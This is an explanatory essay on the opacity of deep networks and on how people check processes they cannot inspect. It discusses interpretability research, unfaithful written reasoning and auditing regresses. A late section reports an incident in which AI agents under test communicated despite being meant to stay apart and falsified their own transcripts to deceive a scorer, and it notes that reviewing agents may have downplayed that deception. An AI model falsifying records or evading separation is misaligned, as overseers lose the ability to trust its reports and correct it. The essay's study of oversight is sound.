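Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) named this problem representational opacity in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*. (Rafael Alvarado is not the Alvarado who argued that some opacity is independent of the agent.) They discussed representations whose features "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", such as the 0.73 in the benefit office's network. The idea is close to Burrell's third kind of opacity. Alvarado and Humphreys also asked whether some of these representations are permanently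 unknowable.

Humphreys later gave two reasons why the representations in deep (many-layered) networks are hard to read. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti explains both in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. The representations are *implicit*, so a reader has to work out what they refer to, often without knowing how. They are also *distributed*, meaning that many units help represent each feature and each unit helps represent many features.

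Suppose two units in the benefit office's network have the values A = 0.73 and B = 0.21. Their sum, 0.94, indicates how irregular the claimant's income is, and their difference, 0.52, indicates how recently she moved house. An official who looks only at A cannot tell irregular income from a recent move, since either could make A high. He can read both if someone tells him to add and subtract the two values. But no one designed these combinations or wrote them down, and other combinations may match no concept he has.

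In many older scientific models, the builder decides what each part stands for. Greif discusses a machine by the economist Bill Phillips in which water running through tubes and valves represents money moving through an economy. A student who opens a valve and sees the level in a tank fall knows which economic quantity has fallen. In a deep network, nobody has decided what each unit stands for.

### Whether scientists have lost control

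Humphreys was pessimistic about what this meant for science. Instruments had already taken over some of the work of the human senses, but he thought computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Scientists normally judge a tool by translating what it does into the terms of their own field. Deep networks construct their own internal representations, which may capture aspects of the world that people cannot interpret. When scientists cannot make the translation, they lose their usual means of judging and correcting the tool.

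Ratti recasts this as a question about *epistemic control*, adapting an idea from debates about who is responsible for autonomous weapons. Scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions:

- *Tracking* requires that the method responds to standards that scientists in the field accept, and that they can establish this.
- *Tracing* requires that at least one scientist can understand, in the field's own terms, how the method produced its result.

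His example of a method that meets both is the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Biologists can compare each stage with accepted benchmarks and explain how the final result came about.

Deep networks can fail both conditions. A network may distinguish images of cancer from other images by using non-medical information that happens to be in the files, rather than anything a doctor would count as evidence. Its performance may also drop when someone changes a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice, for reasons its builders could not have anticipated.

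Ratti still thinks Humphreys exaggerated, partly because the control scientists need depends on their goal. Biologists who want to explain a cancer have to know how genes and other components act on one another, and a large network does not show them this. But those who want to sort tumours into molecular types can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, so tracking is possible for that purpose even though the network is opaque.

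He also points out that the internal representations are only one part of a machine-learning system. People choose the question, prepare the data and decide what counts as good performance. Suppose a network examines a set of images, 100 of which show tumours. With a strict threshold, it flags 70 images, 63 of them correctly, and misses 37 tumours. With a lenient threshold, it flags 150 images, 95 of them correctly, and misses 5 tumours, but raises 55 false alarms instead of 7. A doctor can choose between these thresholds by considering how serious each kind of mistake is, without examining the network's weights.

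These arguments show that scientists can control a great deal without reading the network. However, Humphreys was mainly concerned with the part they cannot read, and the doctor's choice of threshold does not change that part. The argument from goals also depends on a good comparison. If all the test images come from one hospital, a network that relies on that hospital's labels could pass. Nor does the argument help someone who needs the reason for a decision. If a claimant asks why the office refused her, the fact that its network usually agrees with caseworkers does not answer her question.

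Ratti concludes that control is only partial, because the tool also influences the goals. Networks are better at prediction and classification than at explanation, so biologists who rely on them may gradually give explanation a lower priority. They could then report that the network meets their standards, even though they adopted those standards because the network could meet them.

### Whether this opacity is new or fundamental

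Boge and Grünke add a third definition of opacity to Humphreys's two. A process is *fundamentally* opaque if no agent of any kind could know all its relevant elements. Their test is whether Laplace's demon could know them. The demon could follow both the training of a network and its later calculations, so neither is fundamentally opaque.

They also argue that the number of steps is not the only obstacle for people, though one of their figures exaggerates that number. They count about a million million paths through a network with five hidden layers of 300 units each. But a computer does not follow each path separately. It gets from the first of these layers to the last with 4 × 300² = 360,000 multiplications and about as many additions, which the clerk could check in a year. Better evidence for their claim comes from Boge, who observes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific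 Knowledge* that even in networks small enough to inspect, it is not initially clear what the individual units are doing.

Particle physicists have tried to find out what networks learn. Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained deep networks on 2.6 million simulated examples to tell signs of hypothetical particles from ordinary collisions. Deep networks given almost raw measurements did better than shallow networks that were also given quantities physicists had derived from those measurements. Letting the deep networks find the useful relations gave better results, but the physicists knew less about which relations the networks used.

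Chang and colleagues (2018) tested what information a network used to detect a hypothetical heavy particle. They reweighted the data so that the mass calculated from the collision products no longer helped. For one version of the particle, performance fell to 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a second version, it stayed above 0.6 until they also removed information about the particles' directions. Boge takes such failures to indicate that the network had discovered the relevant quantities itself. The experiment shows that the network relied on information about the mass, but not that any combination of its units held a value for the mass. The physicists also knew which quantities to remove because they had specified the hypothetical particle.

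They would have no such list for an unexpected signal in real data. Boge and Grünke call this *model-opacity*. The network detects a pattern, but no known procedure leads from the pattern to the physical theory behind it. Boge and Grünke speculate that even the demon might be unable to find one. They also say that model-opacity is not unique to machine learning. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula for a pattern in the light that hydrogen gives off, and physicists could not explain it until the early quantum theory.

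The Balmer example suggests that model-opacity concerns the phenomenon being modelled rather than the network. Anyone could work through Balmer's short formula, but nobody understood the hydrogen it described. Physicists could likewise know exactly how a network had reached its output and still lack a theory of the particles. Model-opacity may well be the most lasting of these problems, but it should not count as evidence that the network's own steps are unknowable.

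Boge and Grünke, and separately Greif, conclude that deep networks are not opaque in a fundamentally new way. Boge and Grünke compare them to scientific instruments, whose makers also rely partly on trial and experience. Greif attributes the problem to computer models in general. A computer can carry out any calculation that someone can specify, so the calculation alone does not show which part of the world it is about. This is true, but the programmer of the rent simulation can show what her calculation is about by naming her variables. In a trained network, someone has to discover what the variables stand for, if they stand for anything.

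### Finding names for the steps

Researchers have worked out what the learned steps mean in at least one small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then worked out how it did so. The network represents the numbers as angles, like positions on a clock face with 113 marks. To add 50 and 80, it starts at zero, turns 50 marks and then another 80, and ends at mark 17, which is the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. The weights carry out these turns with sines and cosines. Nobody designed this method, but a reader who knows school trigonometry can follow it. The exact task and the familiar mathematics made the researchers' work much easier.

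In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic attempted something similar on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models. Because each unit in the model helps represent many things, the researchers trained a substitute for parts of it, made up of 30 million "features" of which only a few are active at a time. They worked out what a feature represented by looking at the texts that activated it. For a particular prompt, they could then draw a graph of the features that had influenced one another on the way to the next token.

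One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to the output "Austin". To test this reading, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento". A plausible graph can still be wrong, but this one correctly predicted the effect of a change.

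Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs covered only part of the calculation. The substitute model did not reproduce the original exactly, and the method did not explain how the original selects which earlier words to draw on. Anthropic also reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

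A few hours is still far less than 136,000 years of checking arithmetic. It takes less time because a few large, named steps replace billions of small ones. Durán and Formanek's programmer does the same when she treats a half-adder as one step, but she knows what is inside the half-adder. The researcher who labels a feature "Texas" has inferred its role from examples, and the feature may also do something those examples did not reveal. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes "representation" in the sense of standing for something from "representation" in the sense of playing a certain role within a system. Swapping Texas for California is good evidence about the feature's role.

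The easiest features to find may also not be the most important. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. In the benefit office's network, for example, household size might be easy to detect. A complicated combination of irregular income, rent and past moves might affect the score just as much but be represented much more weakly. An auditor who found only household size could give a clear but misleading explanation of the refusals.

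### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reported the steps that led to the answer, people could survey those steps without examining the weights. But Crooked Timber points out that a language model lacks clear access to its own underlying machinery. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the sum while another determined that it must end in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

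In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic systematically tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once on their own and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. On average, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

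In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unreliable reasoning without adding hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. If it does so consistently and gives a plausible argument each time, something other than the arguments probably decided the answers. They found this pattern in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

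The two studies give very different figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they measure different things. A model needs no written working to use a hint that supplies the answer, so the text may omit the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found later in 2025 that the written reasoning almost always revealed a hint that was too complicated to use without working through it. The text is therefore most informative when the model needs it to do the task. Otherwise, it may be a plausible argument for an answer the model reached in another way. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

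A well-written explanation of a refusal is therefore weak evidence of why the benefit office's model refused. An official could test the explanation by changing the facts it mentions. If the letter gives the claimant's savings as the reason, but the model still refuses when the official enters savings of zero, the explanation is at best incomplete.

### Readable models and unnoticed errors

One response to this opacity is to use a model small enough for people to read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants that tested whether this helps. Participants saw details of flats in New York and a model's predicted price for each, then estimated the price themselves. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see how it calculated the price or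 only the result.

Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model understood it better, in the sense that they could predict its output for a new flat more accurately. But they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good, and seeing a model's workings made people less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

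The mistakes occurred with unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Suppose a model adds 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts 260,000. For a flat of 700 square feet with three bathrooms, it gives

3 × 350,000 + 700 × 1,000 − 260,000 = 1,490,000 dollars.

With one bathroom, the same flat would cost 790,000 dollars. Every step is correct and easy to check, but few buyers would pay an extra 700,000 dollars for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat. A participant busy following the sum may not consider whether the price is realistic for the flat. Robodebt's averaging had the same weakness, because the division was correct but relied on a false assumption.

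A related study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Both studies mostly concern people with limited time and no special responsibility for the result. An auditor who has a week and expects to find errors may do much better with a readable model, and would have little to examine without one. But the experiments show that making the steps readable does not ensure that people will question them.

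### In principle, or only so far

A trained network is surveyable in principle if the survey only has to confirm that the arithmetic is right. An untiring reader could do this, or 1.6 million clerks for each token. One person working by hand could never check the arithmetic of a large language model, so for that person the model is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. The claimant and her adviser also want to know what the steps represent and which of them led to the refusal. Nobody can yet answer those questions completely for large models.

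"Yet" is justified because no one has shown that such an answer is impossible. The network that adds numbers as angles was representationally opaque until researchers explained it, and Anthropic's graphs made part of a much larger model readable. *Solving the Black Box Problem* notes that better tools can reduce even essential opacity. The three-quarters of prompts that researchers could not explain in 2025 may still be explained later.

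Some networks may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. Their outputs may depend on thousands of small influences that no shorter description captures, just as there seems to be no faster way to find the outcome of some patterns in the Game of Life than to run the game. The complete explanation of such an output would be the calculation itself.

Even a successful explanation might not give the claimant the justification she hoped for. Suppose researchers fully worked out how the benefit office's small network operates and found that her score of 0.41 came mainly from a combination of her postcode, her age and the month in which she applied. The network would no longer be opaque, and she would know both why the office had refused her and that the law accepts none of this as a reason.

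## Tests, auditors and records in place of checking every step

Most people who depend on an automated process will never go through its steps, and nobody can go through all the steps of a long simulation or a large learned model. People still have to decide whether to act on the results, and they usually rely on tests of the process, people appointed to oversee it, or records that might explain a failure afterwards.

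### Reliability instead of inspection

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. He later compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If it makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is only luck. The drinker does not need to know how the machine works.

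Durán and Formanek apply this idea to simulations in their computational reliabilism, but they depart from Goldman on one point. For an ordinary reliabilist it is enough that the process *is* reliable, whether or not the believer has any reason to think so. Durán and Formanek object that this cannot explain why scientists work so hard at testing their methods, so they require anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons. They name four sources of such reasons:

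- *Verification and validation*: verification shows that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis*: researchers find out whether differently built models give the same result.
- *Track record*: the techniques used in the simulation have a history of successes and failures.
- *Expert judgement*: specialists approve the assumptions and decide what range of results is plausible.

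Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger. But validation needs data, and they acknowledge that climate scientists, who have too little, rely more heavily on experts. The benefit office also lacks the data to validate its rent simulation, because it would have to wait five years to compare the predictions with what happened. Even then, the office's help would distort the comparison by making the households that received it less likely to run short.

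A method's good track record can mislead when people put the method to a new use. A simulation that has predicted employees' incomes well may be poor at predicting the incomes of the self-employed.

Robustness has a less obvious weakness, which is that simulations can agree because they share an error. Durán and Formanek give the example of Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although it affected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population in the second. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as good reason to believe the timing, but both simulations started from the same conditions. If those conditions had placed the first infections two weeks too late, both would probably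 have put the peak too late and still agreed.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the benefit office tests its neural network on 3,000 claims for which it knows the right decision, and the network gets them all right. If the network decides a fraction p of claims wrongly, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, this gives

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497.

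A network that fails on 0.1 per cent of claims or more would therefore have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. Statisticians say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 tests without a failure.

The bound applies only to claims like those tested. If the office tests the network only on claims from people in steady jobs, but 2 per cent of all claimants have irregular incomes, the network could decide all of their claims wrongly and still pass. In a year with 100,000 claims, that would mean 2,000 wrong decisions, when the bound had led the office to expect fewer than 100.

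Drawing the test claims at random from all claims would solve this problem, because about 60 of the 3,000 would involve irregular incomes. Random sampling would help less with very small groups. If one claimant in 10,000 is a foster carer, there is a 74 per cent chance that the sample contains none. In that case the bound would still be correct for claims as a whole, but the office would have learnt nothing about how its network handles foster carers' claims.

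Testers may also not know which features of their test cases matter. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, mentions programs for diagnosing skin cancer that associated cancer with rulers in the photographs, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. Such a program could do well on new photographs from the same clinics but fail at a clinic that puts a ruler beside every lesion.

Random sampling does not protect against someone who looks for a case that will make the process fail. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a small printed patch that Brown and colleagues designed to confuse image classifiers. To a person it looks like a jumble of colours, but classifiers given a picture containing it reported a toaster, almost regardless of what else the picture showed. A sample of ordinary photographs would not contain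 the patch, so a classifier could pass a million tests on such photographs and still be fooled by it.

Finally, someone has to supply the correct answers for the tests. A reader of Schliesser's post on language models suggested testing them on questions with known answers that are not in their training data, and following up any odd behaviour with related questions. Keeping the questions out of the training data stops a model from passing by memorising the answers, but it does not help if the answers used for marking are wrong. The benefit office's network learnt from caseworkers' decisions, so if caseworkers also mark its tests, any mistake they habitually make will count as correct.

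The office therefore needs a reason to trust the caseworkers, perhaps a supervisor who rechecks some of their files, and then a reason to trust the supervisor. Durán and Formanek recognise this difficulty and require a chain of reliable processes behind every result. In their example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated takes its starting positions from a faulty random-number generator, so nobody can trust its results. They admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends.

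### Rousseau's ruler

Governments faced this problem long before computers. In 1755 Rousseau argued in *A Discourse on Political Economy* that the rules for running a household would not suit a state, partly because a state is so much larger. A father can see everything for himself, but a ruler "sees hardly anything save through the eyes of others". A ruler needs officials because a person's abilities do not grow in proportion to what he governs.

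*On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining* extends this point to the ruler's officials and any inspectors he sets over them, whose work he cannot see either. Prony's office had the same problem on a small scale. A census, registers of births and deeds, or street cameras would let the ruler see the population more directly, but they also depend on people and equipment he cannot oversee, so they add another layer of opacity. Schliesser expects machines built to check AI systems to be opaque too, and to need people to maintain and repair them. This is one reason he thinks skilled human checkers will become more valuable.

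This is the same regress as in Durán and Formanek's footnote. The benefit office relies on the network because of the tests, on the tests because of the caseworkers, and on the caseworkers because of their supervisor. Rousseau's ruler relies on a tax collector's figures because of an inspector, and on the inspector because of a minister. In each case, someone who cannot inspect a process relies on a check that is no easier for them to inspect. The main difference is that a tax collector, unlike a faulty random-number generator, may have a motive to deceive.

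The regress need not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose an office has 1,000 caseworkers and employs one inspector for every ten people in the layer below. It needs 100 inspectors, 10 senior inspectors and one chief, which adds about 11 per cent to its staff. Schliesser himself notes that diminishing returns limit how far such layers grow.

A check can be less opaque than the work it checks. One directly calculated logarithm could expose an error in 200 rows of Prony's tables, and a small program can check a formal proof that took years to find. A minister who cannot read 100,000 decisions can spend a day going through 20 files with the chief inspector. Schliesser's prediction that opacity will govern bureaucratic life "all the way down" is therefore too strong, because a chain of checks can end in one that a person can survey. But the minister has then seen only 0.02 per cent of the decisions,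 and he depends on everyone below him for the rest.

Rousseau also describes a rule that would make some inspection unnecessary. He reports that in China the prince always decided against his officers in their disputes with the people. Rousseau presents this as a way of following the general will, not of supervising officials, but it would give them a strong reason to avoid disputes whether or not anyone was watching. It would also penalise officials who rightly refused a claim, so a benefit office that followed this rule would soon pay almost everyone who complained.

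### When two checks count as one

How much another layer of checking helps depends on whether it catches different errors. Suppose the benefit office wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and an auditor who reviews the refusals misses 10 per cent of the mistakes, or 100. If a second auditor also misses 10 per cent, independently of the first, about 10 of the 1,000 mistakes, or 1 per cent, will get past both. But if all their misses happen because both follow a manual that tells them to accept averaged income, the second auditor will miss the same 100 mistakes as the first, and together they will still miss 10 per cent.

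Most real cases are somewhere in between. If 60 of each auditor's 100 misses come from the manual and 40 are independent slips, both will miss the 60 and about 2 others. Ten more auditors with the same manual would probably catch those 2, but none of the 60. An official who believed all twelve auditors were independent would expect them to miss one mistake in a trillion, but they would miss 6 per cent.

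Hiring another auditor is therefore often less useful than using another method or source of information. An auditor who phones employers to ask when people worked could find many of the 60 mistakes the others miss, even if she is more careless. The same applies when one AI system checks another, because two copies of a model are likely to share many weaknesses, and two different models trained on similar text may too.

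### Reconstructing a failure

An error that checks miss may matter less if investigators can find its cause afterwards. Schliesser uses the example of aircraft, drawing on his teacher George Smith, a philosopher who also specialised in turbine failures. Aeroplanes carry recorders that store instrument readings, and after a crash investigators may also reassemble the wreckage in a hangar. They work backwards from this evidence to the cause. Even an inconclusive investigation can be useful because, as Smith argued, being unable to rule out a factor can be reason enough to guard against it in future.

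Schliesser claims that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder. Investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster, but not which instructions or internal states led to that output. He wonders whether devices to monitor these could ever be built at a reasonable cost.

The main obstacle is interpreting the data, not collecting it. A company can save a model's weights, the text it received and the random numbers used to select each token, and then repeat the calculation almost exactly, which no one can do with a flight. But a flight recorder stores labelled quantities such as altitude and airspeed, and an investigator knows what a sudden drop in either means. The numbers inside a language model have no such labels, apart from the features that interpretability researchers have managed to name.

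Language models that work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, also leave records that people can read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on such records to examine an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

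They used these records to put the main events in order and work out how the agents had divided tasks among themselves. They concluded that about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that a mistaken belief explained much of the agents' behaviour. The agents thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

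To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They judged that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small and easy to spot, but the report notes that a successful enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. Aircraft investigators do not have this problem, because an aeroplane cannot edit its own flight recorder. METR also could not question the research model or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

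METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has called for investigations to try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The August report is thus closer to a description of the behaviour than to an explanation of its cause.

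The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 98 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and checked what it could by hand.

This brought back the regress, because the reading agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis that were themselves hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, a reading agent failed to make clear that another agent had acted deceptively. When METR asked a second reading agent to review the case, it had the same blind spot and replied that the first account might have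 overstated the problem.

METR saw no specific case of the reading agents lying, but could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators. By Smith's standard, that possibility is reason enough to take precautions, such as giving some of the same transcripts to another company's model and to more human readers. Still, METR says it could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI assistance. Schliesser's claim therefore applies to the model's internal states, but much less to what the agents did and wrote.

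### Human experts are opaque too

In a comment on Schliesser's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran said that relying on a language model is often opaque in the same way as relying on a human expert. An experienced doctor, for example, may recognise an illness at a glance without being able to say how. Easwaran added that earlier computers had made many processes more transparent, and that language models are in some sense undoing this. Schliesser agreed about experts but thought earlier computers had generally replaced one kind of opacity with another. He mentioned databases that were built to provide transparency but that almost nobody now knows how to preserve.

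Another reader, D. S. Battistoli, argued that language models differ from bureaucracies because no auditor could find out why a model acted as it did, however much time passed. A ruler can send an auditor to investigate a bureaucracy, and although witnesses may lie or forget, the auditor can in principle discover the reasons for its actions. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out future methods for explaining what a model did.

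The contrast is real but less sharp than Battistoli suggests. An official who has to explain a year-old refusal may sincerely give a reason that played no part in it. A model can also generate explanations of its decision when questioned, and these may be wrong too. The auditor has more ways to test the official's answer, because she can compare it with his notes and his colleagues' memories. He also risks his job if he lies. But she can submit the same claim to a model a thousand times, changing one fact each time, and the model will not retain the earlier versions, whereas an official would soon notice what she was doing.

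The auditor can do this only if the office has kept the model. An office that retrains its network every month would have to store each version for as long as claimants can appeal against its decisions.

Another reply to the worry about opacity is that people often have good reason to follow guidance they cannot judge. Ferreira calls this *mere conformity*, and calls it *knowing conformity* when the person also understands why the guidance is right. A child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns. Patients follow medical advice, and a court that lacks the expertise to judge a matter may accept another court's finding. A bank manager who follows a lending program is in a similar position, provided the program sorts applicants well enough. Ferreira argues that if people refused all such guidance, they could achieve only what they could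 work out for themselves.

Ferreira assumes from the start that the process works, so the argument shows only that opacity is not automatically a reason to reject guidance. The bank also has more options than the argument suggests. It might use a simpler program that its staff can read instead of relying on the manager's own judgement, and it ought to compare the two programs before choosing the opaque one.

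Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second best. A manager may notice that customer reviews affect the program's score, but he does not know how much, so he cannot safely use this knowledge to judge a business himself. If a human colleague had scored the business, he could at least ask her to explain her reasoning.

Koskinen has a more basic objection to treating AI systems like human experts. She draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trust can be betrayed but reliance can only be disappointed. If a climber's rope snaps, she is disappointed in the rope, but a friend who knew it was frayed and kept quiet has betrayed her. In large scientific projects nobody can check everything, so researchers have to trust their colleagues to follow accepted procedures and report honestly, and trust the reviewers and others who police the work. When scientists use an instrument they do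 not understand, they trust the people who built and understand it.

Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails when a system is opaque even to its developers. Nobody understands such a system well enough to take full responsibility for how it works, so scientists rely on it without having a suitable person to trust. She thinks Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use opaque systems, but criticizes them for not distinguishing trust from reliance and for ignoring responsibility.

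One possible reply is that people already take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. Companies sold aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, yet they could still answer for its purity and their claims about it. Ferreira holds that the people who design and use an algorithm are accountable for the data they train it on, the goal they set and the role they give it.

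This reply works less well when a system makes trade-offs that nobody chose. Suppose a program for reading scans misses more tumours in older patients but raises fewer false alarms in younger ones. Someone ought to answer for that balance, yet the program's developers may not know it exists. A hospital that tested the program separately on each age group would find out, and whoever kept using the program after that could reasonably be held responsible. Testing can therefore sometimes close Koskinen's gap in responsibility, even if nobody understands the program's internal steps, but only if someone thinks to test for the right difference.

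### A correct refusal without a reason

Whether an opaque judgement is acceptable depends partly on what the person receiving it is entitled to. A traveller who checks the weather forecast mainly wants it to be right, and a good track record gives her enough reason to believe it. A benefit office that refuses a claim is using legal power over the claimant, so it can still owe her a reason even if it is justified in believing that the refusal is correct.

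If the office's network is right about 99.9 per cent of claims, 100 out of 100,000 people still receive a wrong decision. Telling them the accuracy rate does not help any of them show that her own case is one of the mistakes. But if the office tells a claimant that it refused her because she earns 1,200 euros a month, she can reply that she earned this only in March. In the credit-score case C-203/22, the customer had a right to an explanation of the decision about her specifically.

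Ferreira makes a related point against reliabilism. Even if a bank manager is justified in believing a reliable program's output about an applicant, he still does not know when the program will go wrong, how to repair it, or whom to hold to account, and reliabilism was never meant to settle those questions.

An official who refused claims on a hunch would also owe claimants a reason, even if his hunches were right 99.9 per cent of the time. Easwaran's comparison with human experts therefore supports using opaque systems mainly where people would accept an unexplained human judgement, as a patient might accept a doctor's first suspicion before test results arrive. It does little to justify refusing benefits without explanation.

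Giving reasons can also make decisions more reliable, because claimants have information that the auditors lack. The twelve auditors missed the wrongful refusals of 60 people, all of whom know when they worked and what they earned. Most of them could spot the mistake immediately if their letters stated the income the office had assumed.
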